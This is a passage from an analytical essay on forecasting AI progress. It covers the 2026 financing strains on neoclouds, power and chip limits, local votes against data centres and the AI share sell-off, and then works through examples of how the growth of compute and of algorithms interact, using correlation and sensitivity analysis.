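The neoclouds, companies that borrow to build data centres and rent them to AI developers, depend most on future revenue. In 2026, Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to another neocloud, Lambda. Even so, neoclouds are spending far more cash than they earn, according to *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026). At the end of August, Nscale had $103.4 billion of contracts under which customers must pay whether or not they use the computing, but only $2.6 billion of that came from active contracts.

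Such a commitment exposes other companies to Anthropic's financial risk. Anthropic needs growing revenue or continued investment to pay Nscale, and its promise to pay makes lenders more willing to fund Nscale. A disappointing year at one AI lab could therefore lead several other companies to build less. Forecasters who add up announced commitments may also count the same chips twice, once as the lab's spending and once as the neocloud's.

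Lenders had become more cautious by the autumn. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that worldwide issuance of AI-related debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Two months are weak evidence of a trend, since a few very large deals can dominate any one month, but Parekh also quotes a data centre executive who told the Financial Times that financing had become much harder.

### Power and chip supply

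Supply can limit how much companies invest in computing, even when they have the money. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter instead of the roughly $50 billion it had planned, and lowered its plan for the year by $5 billion, because outside suppliers delivered data centre capacity late. A forecaster who saw only the spending figures might easily have mistaken the shortfall for weaker demand.

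Waiting for electricity causes some of the longest delays. Microsoft withdrew from a planned Nscale data centre in Essex, England, where connection problems had delayed the expected power supply until the 2030s. Morgan Stanley projects that US data centres will be 32 gigawatts short of the power they need by 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026). At the ratio of power to chips in Nscale's Texas plan, 32 gigawatts would supply about 14 million chips.

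Developers can partly work around a weak grid. Epoch AI expects them to spread large AI workloads over several data centres, and SpaceX plans a gas plant of about 750 MW for its own site in southern Texas. These solutions cost more, so a given budget buys less compute.

A chip shortage would have a similar effect through prices. Suppose spending on chips grows by 70% in a year but factories can supply only 40% more computing. The price of each operation then rises by about 21%, so a dollar buys 18% fewer operations instead of the 49% more expected from the trend. A forecaster who extended the trends in spending and in performance per dollar separately would expect 2.5 times as much new computing as the year before, but the actual figure would be only 1.4 times.

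### The local votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and 40 of the results favoured restrictions or opposed development, according to *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026). At least 14 Ohio municipalities approved bans or other limits. *After the midterms, Big Tech's AI data center problem* (Herrera, 2026) reports that voters in Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a data centre of up to 1.4 gigawatts, recalled the mayor and two commissioners who had supported the project.

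Local opposition had already stopped projects before the vote. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, cites a count of 16 US projects that ended in the third quarter after community pushback, compared with 7 a year earlier. The 16 projects represented about $64 billion of planned investment. But a project's planned investment doesn't show how much computing capacity the world loses, because the developer may build elsewhere and would have spread the spending over several years.

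The most important contest was for governor of Texas, where companies plan to build about a quarter of new US AI infrastructure, according to *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk’s plans* (Bickerton, 2026). The winner, Gina Hinojosa, had promised an immediate moratorium on new approvals. The outgoing governor, Greg Abbott, had stopped new grid connections in August, when developers were seeking to connect more than 400 gigawatts of data centres. *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race* (Kearney and Crooks, 2026) compares this to the power needs of the entire US South. In September Abbott also paused environmental permits.

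After the election, permits in Texas became easier to get for a while. The state's environmental agency had resumed issuing them by 16 November, and one of the first went to SpaceX's gas plant. Hinojosa takes office on 19 January and can replace Abbott's orders at once, but laws passed in the spring generally wouldn't take effect until September 2027.

Hess (2026) reports in *US election backlash reshapes AI data center expansion strategies* that, in early responses to the backlash, OpenAI pledged to limit its effects on local resources and Nvidia turned towards refitting small existing sites. Meta's president said every large cloud company was considering whether to build outside the United States. Most projects due in 2027 were already under way, so any loss of compute would probably come mainly from 2028 onwards.

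The vote did not cause Microsoft to decline the 700-megawatt expansion of Nscale's Texas campus. News outlets reported the decision two days after the vote, but Microsoft had made it months before Nscale's September share-offering filing. Nscale was discussing the capacity with other customers, so the expansion had not necessarily been cancelled.

The votes also suggest that faster investment can strengthen opposition, which then slows investment. Critics object to higher power bills, noise, water use and pollution, all of which increase as companies build more. *GATE*'s investment equations make rapid building more expensive but don't include this political reaction.

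### The fall in AI shares

On 5 November the S&P 500 share index fell 4.4%, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq entered a correction, meaning it had fallen at least 10% from its peak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Chip companies and neoclouds were among the worst hit. Two weeks later, AI shares fell around the world despite Anthropic's record share offering the day before (Morningstar, 2026, *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount*).

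The votes were probably only part of the cause. Alphabet's shares had dropped more than 12% on 29 October, after it reported the negative cash flow, and debt issuance had fallen before that. Anthropic's offering also shows that a company can still raise a lot of money while share prices are falling.

Analysts' forecasts changed more than the companies' announced plans did. Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives still expected large technology companies to spend over $1 trillion in 2027, but he now expected spending growth to peak that year rather than in 2028 or 2029. He also estimated that at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the United States would not be built (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*).

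In December Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast of neocloud capital spending from 2027 to 2030 by about 40%, to $755 billion, according to 中财网's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026). It cut its forecasts by 11% for Microsoft and 2% for Amazon, both of which depend less on borrowing than neoclouds do.

A one-time loss of data centres would have little effect on a capability forecast. If compute fell 10% below its expected path, the loss would be 0.05 orders of magnitude, which is less than a month of growth in training compute at the current rate. A 20% loss would set the trend back by about seven weeks.

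Slower growth is more serious. The Bloomberg analysts expect growth in capital spending to fall from about 40% in 2027 to a high single-digit rate in 2028. If all AI spending grew by 8% a year instead of 40%, after four years companies would be buying only about a third as much computing as they otherwise would.

### Do cheaper models reduce spending on compute?

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American models at an apparently much lower cost. Many investors concluded that AI companies would need fewer chips, and Nvidia's shares fell about 17% in one day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued the opposite, citing the Jevons paradox. In the nineteenth century the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because steam power became worth using for more things.

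More efficient algorithms could lower or raise total compute use, depending on how much use grows in response. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed for each answer by a factor of ten. If people then ask for five times as many answers, total compute halves, but if they ask for twenty times as many, it doubles.

A lab that learns to train a model for a tenth of the cost can likewise save the money or spend it on training a better model. Labs that compete to have the best model will usually choose to train a better one, at least while investors are willing to pay.

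Spending rose strongly after DeepSeek released R1, and the four companies plan to spend nearly three times as much in 2026 as they did in 2024. The collapse in demand that some investors feared hasn't happened. But this doesn't show that efficiency raised spending, because if spending would have quadrupled without DeepSeek's methods, those methods lowered it. Over the same period, models became more capable, reasoning models used more compute per answer, and companies responded to one another's building plans. A single release with no comparison group isn't enough evidence to separate the effects of these changes from the effect of efficiency.

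Amazon's figures have the same problem. The number of tokens Bedrock processed rose almost 17-fold in a year, while its largest customers' spending rose almost sevenfold. If the two figures covered the same customers, the average price of a token would have fallen by about 60%, and use would have risen far more than enough to offset the lower price. But many customers probably used more tokens because the models could do more, and would have done so even at the old price.

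A forecaster who includes this link must also decide whether faster algorithmic progress raises or lowers compute growth. Suppose each extra unit of compute growth adds 0.39 units to algorithmic growth, as in the transformer example, and each extra unit of algorithmic growth either adds 0.5 units to compute growth or subtracts 0.5. If a financing squeeze directly cuts compute growth by 0.35 OOM a year, the total cut after feedback is 0.43 OOM a year when the link is positive and 0.29 when it is negative. After four years, effective compute, which includes algorithmic progress, is 2.4 OOM lower with a positive link and 1.6 OOM lower with a negative one, a difference of about sixfold.

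The value of 0.5 is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure. A positive link between better methods and spending seems more likely while labs compete for customers and money is available. If lenders and investors set a fixed budget, labs might use better methods mainly to save money.

### One shock, several trends

An AI lab pays for training runs, experiments, data and staff from the same budget, so a loss of funding can slow growth in all four. Other shocks affect fewer trends or take longer to have an effect. The table gives rough judgments for some shocks.

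| Shock | Compute for training and experiments | Data and staff | When compute growth slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors stop funding AI labs | less money | less money | within months, unless contracts prevent it |
| Lenders stop funding new data centres | fewer chips in use | little direct change | after one or two years |
| US localities ban new data centres | fewer or costlier sites | little direct change | mostly from 2028 |
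| A major chip factory closes | fewer chips, at higher prices | labs may shift money to them | within months |

Long contracts can change which trend slows first. Suppose a lab has a yearly budget of $10 billion and must spend $6 billion of it on compute, whether or not it uses that compute. If the budget falls by 30%, the lab has only $1 billion left for everything else, down from $4 billion. Its compute stays the same for a while, but it has to cut staff, data and other spending by 75%. Someone who tracked only compute would miss the slowdown in research until later.

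These differences are a good reason for a forecast to describe the shock itself before adjusting each trend. If a lab's funding falls by 30%, its algorithmic progress will probably slow as well. But a local ban on data centres doesn't reduce the supply of text or make researchers leave.

### Forecasts that investors read

Forecasters also influence the investment they are trying to predict. Sarma and colleagues say that compute-centric models and analyses of AI takeoff "increasingly shape expectations and investment in AI". A forecast of fast progress can therefore help bring that progress about, as Moore's law did, and a gloomy forecast can slow it. For example, if an analyst predicts that neoclouds will build less, lenders may charge them more, which then causes them to build less.

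Investment is harder to use as evidence of future AI progress when forecasts influence it. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment among the signals with predictive value, because investors risk their own money on what they believe. Suppose a forecaster gives fast AI progress a 50% chance and thinks an investment boom is twice as likely if fast progress is coming as if it isn't. Seeing a boom should raise that chance to 67%. But if investors were only acting on published forecasts the forecaster had already read, the boom would provide no new information about progress. The chance should then stay at 50%, apart from any effect of the extra chips on progress itself.

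Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, which is hard in a small field. For example, Google DeepMind commissioned Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which argues that investment of hundreds of billions of dollars could be justified. Epoch AI states that the conclusions are the authors' own, and the commission doesn't make the analysis wrong. But investors who treat the report and Google's spending as two separate reasons for confidence may be counting some of the same beliefs twice.

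## A small forecast worked with and without interactions

This section uses the earlier example, in which effective compute grows by 4.6 OOM over four years, with 2.6 from compute (0.65 a year) and 2.0 from algorithms (0.5 a year). The growth rates, spreads and probabilities are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

### If compute growth halves

Halving compute growth removes 1.3 OOM over the four years. A forecaster who extrapolates each trend separately keeps algorithmic growth unchanged and gets a total of 3.3 OOM. If algorithmic growth also halves, as in the proportional model of Whitfill and colleagues, the total is 2.3 OOM. If scarce compute leads researchers to more efficient methods and raises algorithmic growth by a fifth, the total is 3.7 OOM.

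| Case | Compute (OOM) | Algorithms (OOM) | Total (OOM) | Years behind | Time horizon grows by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 2.6 | 2.0 | 4.6 | – | 123× |
| Compute slows, algorithms unaffected | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 31× |
| Algorithms slow too | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 11× |
| Scarcity speeds up algorithms | 1.3 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 0.8 | 48× |

"Years behind" is the shortfall divided by the original growth rate of 1.15 OOM a year. The last column raises effective compute to the power 0.454, which Whitfill and colleagues estimated from the Llama and Qwen models. Starting from a horizon of one working week, AI would reach tasks that take more than two working years if neither trend slowed, but only about eleven weeks if both did.

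A forecast that ignores the interaction is therefore about ten months too optimistic if algorithmic progress also slows, and about four months too pessimistic if scarcity speeds it up.

A given milestone would be delayed by more than the "years behind" column shows, because growth stays slow while developers catch up. If algorithms are unaffected, effective compute takes 5.6 years instead of four to grow by 4.6 OOM. It takes eight years if both trends slow, and five if scarcity helps algorithmic progress.

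The evidence doesn't settle which case is right. The scale-dependent gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* favour a total below 3.3. According to the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, time horizons grew faster in 2024–2025 although compute costs rose no faster than before, which suggests that capabilities depend less on compute than people had believed. That favours a total of 3.3 or more.

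### Errors that reinforce each other or cancel

Now suppose nobody expects a slowdown, but both growth figures are uncertain. The four-year total for compute has a standard deviation of 0.8 OOM and the total for algorithms one of 0.6. The variance of their sum is

σ² = σ_C² + σ_A² + 2ρσ_Cσ_A,

where σ_C and σ_A are the two standard deviations and ρ is the correlation between them, from −1 to 1. If the errors are independent, the variance is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00. A correlation of 0.7 adds 0.67, and one of −0.5 subtracts 0.48. The table assumes that both uncertainties follow a normal distribution.

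| Correlation | Standard deviation of total (OOM) | 80% interval (OOM) | Chance of less than 3 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.72 | 3.7 to 5.5 | 1% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.3 to 5.9 | 5% |
| 0.7 | 1.29 | 2.9 to 6.3 | 11% |

The central forecast is 4.6 in every row, so the correlation doesn't affect the best guess. It does matter to someone preparing for a very slow or very fast four years.

Correlation has a similar effect on cost estimates. *Correlation between Cost Elements*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the example of an aircraft body whose parts all depend on one contractor's productivity. Adding a correlation of 0.9 between related parts raised the median cost by $1 million, to $2.612 billion, and the 80th percentile by $24 million. GAO advises estimators who have no data to enter a nominal correlation, because entering none understates the range, and cites a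 handbook that recommends 0.3. In the AI example, a correlation of 0.3 would raise the standard deviation from 1.00 to 1.13.

A forecaster who has an estimate of k, the strength of the link from compute growth to algorithmic growth, can calculate the correlation instead of using a default. If nothing else connects the two trends, the correlation is k × σ_C/σ_A. The transformer's k of 0.39 gives a correlation of 0.39 × 0.8/0.6, or 0.52. Newer methods have a much weaker link, with a k of 0.05, which gives a correlation of 0.07.

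Negative correlations can come from how researchers measure algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues calculate it as

growth of algorithmic efficiency = (growth of time horizon / 0.454) − growth of compute.

From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon grew by 0.52 OOM a year, which implies that effective compute grew by about 1.15 OOM a year. If compute grew by 0.65, algorithms contributed the other 0.50. If compute actually grew by 0.75, algorithms contributed 0.40, but the total is still 1.15, so a forecast that extends both trends is unaffected.

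They no longer cancel if compute growth then halves. Over four years, the slowdown would reduce the forecast by 1.5 OOM rather than 1.3 with the corrected figures, so the forecaster who expected 3.3 OOM should have expected 3.1.

Published forecasts sometimes include correlations on purpose. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) links the speed of AI's improvement at coding to the speed of its improvement at research taste. In 17% of its simulations, better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed take less than 0.7 times as long as the last. Among simulations in which AI far outperforms a company's best programmers by 2027, the share is 35%. Some of that increase comes from parameters that matter both before and after AI reaches that level. The direction of the relationship between arrival date and takeoff speed is disputed. Daniel Kokotajlo, one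 of the forecasters, suggests that a late arrival might instead bring an extremely fast takeoff, because so much compute would have accumulated by then.

### One cross-impact step

Suppose an expert gives a 0.40 chance that compute growth halves over the next four years and a 0.25 chance that algorithmic growth does. If compute growth halves, the expert raises the chance that algorithmic growth also halves to 0.45.

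The 0.40 is invented, but a slowdown is a realistic possibility. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5× a year (0.40 OOM) since 2024, compared with roughly 6× (0.78 OOM) in 2023, so its growth rate has already about halved on a logarithmic scale. Developers have also lengthened their training runs by about 1.4× a year (0.15 OOM) since 2020. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and estimates that developers will reach that limit around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). Unless developers then used more chips instead, the trend would fall from 0.65 to 0.50 OOM a year. Halving it would need another cause as well.

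The chance that both trends slow is 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18. If they were independent, it would be 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10. The other probabilities follow by subtraction.

| Outcome | Effective compute (OOM) | Probability if independent | Probability if linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither slows | 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Only algorithms slow | 3.6 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Only compute slows | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Both slow | 2.3 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

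The link makes the worst outcome almost twice as likely, and it also makes the best outcome more likely. The probability-weighted average is 3.83 OOM in both columns, but the standard deviation rises from 0.77 to 0.90 with the link.

The average stays the same because the expert's 0.25 already allowed for a possible compute slowdown. The link makes the two slowdowns more likely to happen together but leaves the overall chance of each unchanged. If the expert instead meant 0.25 as the chance when compute growth does not slow, the link raises the overall chance of slower algorithmic growth to 0.60 × 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.33, and the average falls to 3.75 OOM. The same three numbers therefore widen the forecast in both cases, but whether they also lower its average depends on which question the expert thought they were answering.

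The median is misleading here. It jumps from 3.6 to 4.6 OOM when the forecaster includes the link, because the chance that neither trend slows rises from just below one half to just above it. Reporting only the median would make it seem that interactions add an order of magnitude. The jump arises because the example allows only four outcomes, and it would not occur in a forecast with a continuous range of growth rates.

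### Adding a fall in investment

In this example, investment in AI has a 0.30 chance of falling, and the overall chance of slower compute growth is 0.40. If investment falls, the chance of slower compute growth rises to 0.80, so the probability of both is 0.24. If investment doesn't fall, the chance of slower compute growth is (0.40 − 0.24)/0.70, or about 0.23.

The expert hasn't yet judged how a fall in investment would affect algorithms. Without that judgment, the chance that all three things happen could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.18. This range comes from the same count of possible futures that limits each answer in a matrix.

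If investment affects algorithms only through compute, the chance of all three is 0.24 × 0.45, or about 0.11. But investors also pay for researchers, so suppose the expert adds that a fall in investment would raise the chance of slower algorithmic growth from 0.25 to 0.50.

The matrix now covers every pair, but the chance of all three events could still be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.15. The expert's answers don't determine how likely algorithmic progress is to slow when investment has fallen and compute growth has slowed. They allow any probability from 0.375 to 0.625.

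Gordon's method of multiplying odds gives 0.71, which is outside that range. It applies both effects in full, as if they were separate, even though a fall in investment works partly by slowing compute growth. A forecaster could avoid this double counting by asking the expert about the case in which both events have happened, which takes only one more question when there are three events.

A simpler option for cost estimators is to define a shared risk once and assign it to every part of the project it affects. Whenever the risk occurs in a simulation, all those parts change together. GAO notes that this avoids estimating many pairwise correlations. In an AI forecast, a fall in investment could be such a risk, lowering both compute growth and research hiring in the runs where it occurs.

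The investment links matter most once the forecaster knows whether investment has fallen. Before then, the average is 3.83 OOM with or without them. If investment falls, a forecaster who ignores both links stays at 3.83. One who includes only the effect on compute lowers the forecast to 3.31, and one who includes both lowers it to 3.06, a drop of 0.77 OOM from the original, or about eight months of progress at the old rate. If investment does not fall, the average rises to 4.16.

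### When effects offset each other

A link moves the central forecast when it changes the expected growth of at least one trend by an amount the forecaster hadn't already included. If it changes only which errors or slowdowns occur together, it widens or narrows the range without moving the central forecast. Some links have opposing effects, which can partly or fully offset one another.

Scarcity could offset a compute slowdown in this way. In the opening example, faster algorithmic progress recovers 0.4 of the lost 1.3 OOM. To recover all of it, algorithmic growth would have to rise by 65%, from 0.5 to about 0.83 OOM a year.

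Uncertainty about whether a link raises or lowers growth can also leave the average forecast unchanged. Suppose compute growth has definitely halved, and the forecaster thinks there is a 2/7 chance that algorithmic growth halves and a 5/7 chance that it rises by a fifth. The possible loss is 1.0 OOM and the possible gain is 0.4 OOM. The average is still 3.3 OOM, as in separate extrapolation, even though the forecaster considers only 2.3 and 3.7 possible.

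### Which judgment matters most

GAO's *Steps in Performing a Sensitivity Analysis* recommends changing one assumption at a time while holding the others constant. The table applies this method to the two-event example, using the expert's overall probabilities.

| Assumption | Original value | Range tried | Average effective compute (OOM) | Chance both slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic growth before any slowdown | 0.5 OOM a year | 0.3 to 1.0 | 3.13 to 5.58 | 0.18 |
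| Compute growth before any slowdown | 0.65 OOM a year | 0.5 to 0.8 | 3.35 to 4.31 | 0.18 |
| Share of compute growth lost in a slowdown | 50% | 25% to 100% | 4.09 to 3.31 | 0.18 |
| Chance that compute growth slows | 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.50 | 4.09 to 3.70 | 0.09 to 0.23 |
| Chance that algorithmic growth slows | 0.25 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 3.88 to 3.68 | 0.18 |
| Chance that algorithms slow if compute does | 0.45 | 0.25 to 0.60 | 3.83 | 0.10 to 0.24 |

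The growth rate of algorithms changes the average by 2.45 OOM, more than twice as much as anything else. The strength of the link doesn't change it. The chance that both trends slow depends most on the strength of the link, almost as much on the chance of a compute slowdown, and not at all on the growth rates.

The ranking depends on the ranges used, but the range for algorithmic growth is modest. Whitfill and colleagues estimate the rate at about 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9× to 37×. Over four years that is 2.2 OOM, with an interval of 1.2 to 6.3. The lowest estimate from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is 16× a year, which would add 4.8 OOM. However, it measures how quickly developers catch up with a capability others have already reached. Switching between these estimates would change the forecast more than any interaction in the example.

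Uncertainty about the rate also affects the range more than correlation does. Epoch AI's 80% interval for algorithmic growth corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.2 OOM over four years, instead of 0.6. The total's standard deviation is then 2.3 OOM if the errors are independent and 2.8 at a correlation of 0.7. The wider estimate more than doubles the original standard deviation, and the correlation adds another fifth.

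Changing one assumption at a time can't show the full range, as GAO's *The Limitations of Sensitivity Analysis* warns. Changing three together gives averages that aren't in the table. If algorithmic growth is 0.3 OOM a year, compute growth is 0.5 and the chance of a compute slowdown is 0.50, the average falls to 2.55 OOM. If the three values are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.20, it rises to 6.38.

A larger model shows the same pattern. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, reduces the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model to eight. In the simpler model, research depends on both compute and human labour, and AI automates a growing share of research tasks as effective compute rises. When Kwa varied each parameter in turn, the two that delayed automation most were how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how much extra effective compute it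 takes to automate more tasks. The relative weight of labour and compute made little difference because both grow quickly in the model. It would probably matter more if one of them stopped growing.

Kwa built the simpler model partly because the larger one depends heavily on the assumed shape of the time-horizon trend. Changing that assumption could move the larger model's date for full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

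In Kwa's model, a date after 2036 would require both of the main parameters to be unfavourable. The model draws the two independently, which makes that combination rare. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being unfavourable enough. The chance of both being so is 1% if they are independent, but 5% if one being unfavourable raises the other's chance to 50%. The median year would change little, so a forecaster who reported only the median would miss that a date after 2036 had become five times as likely.
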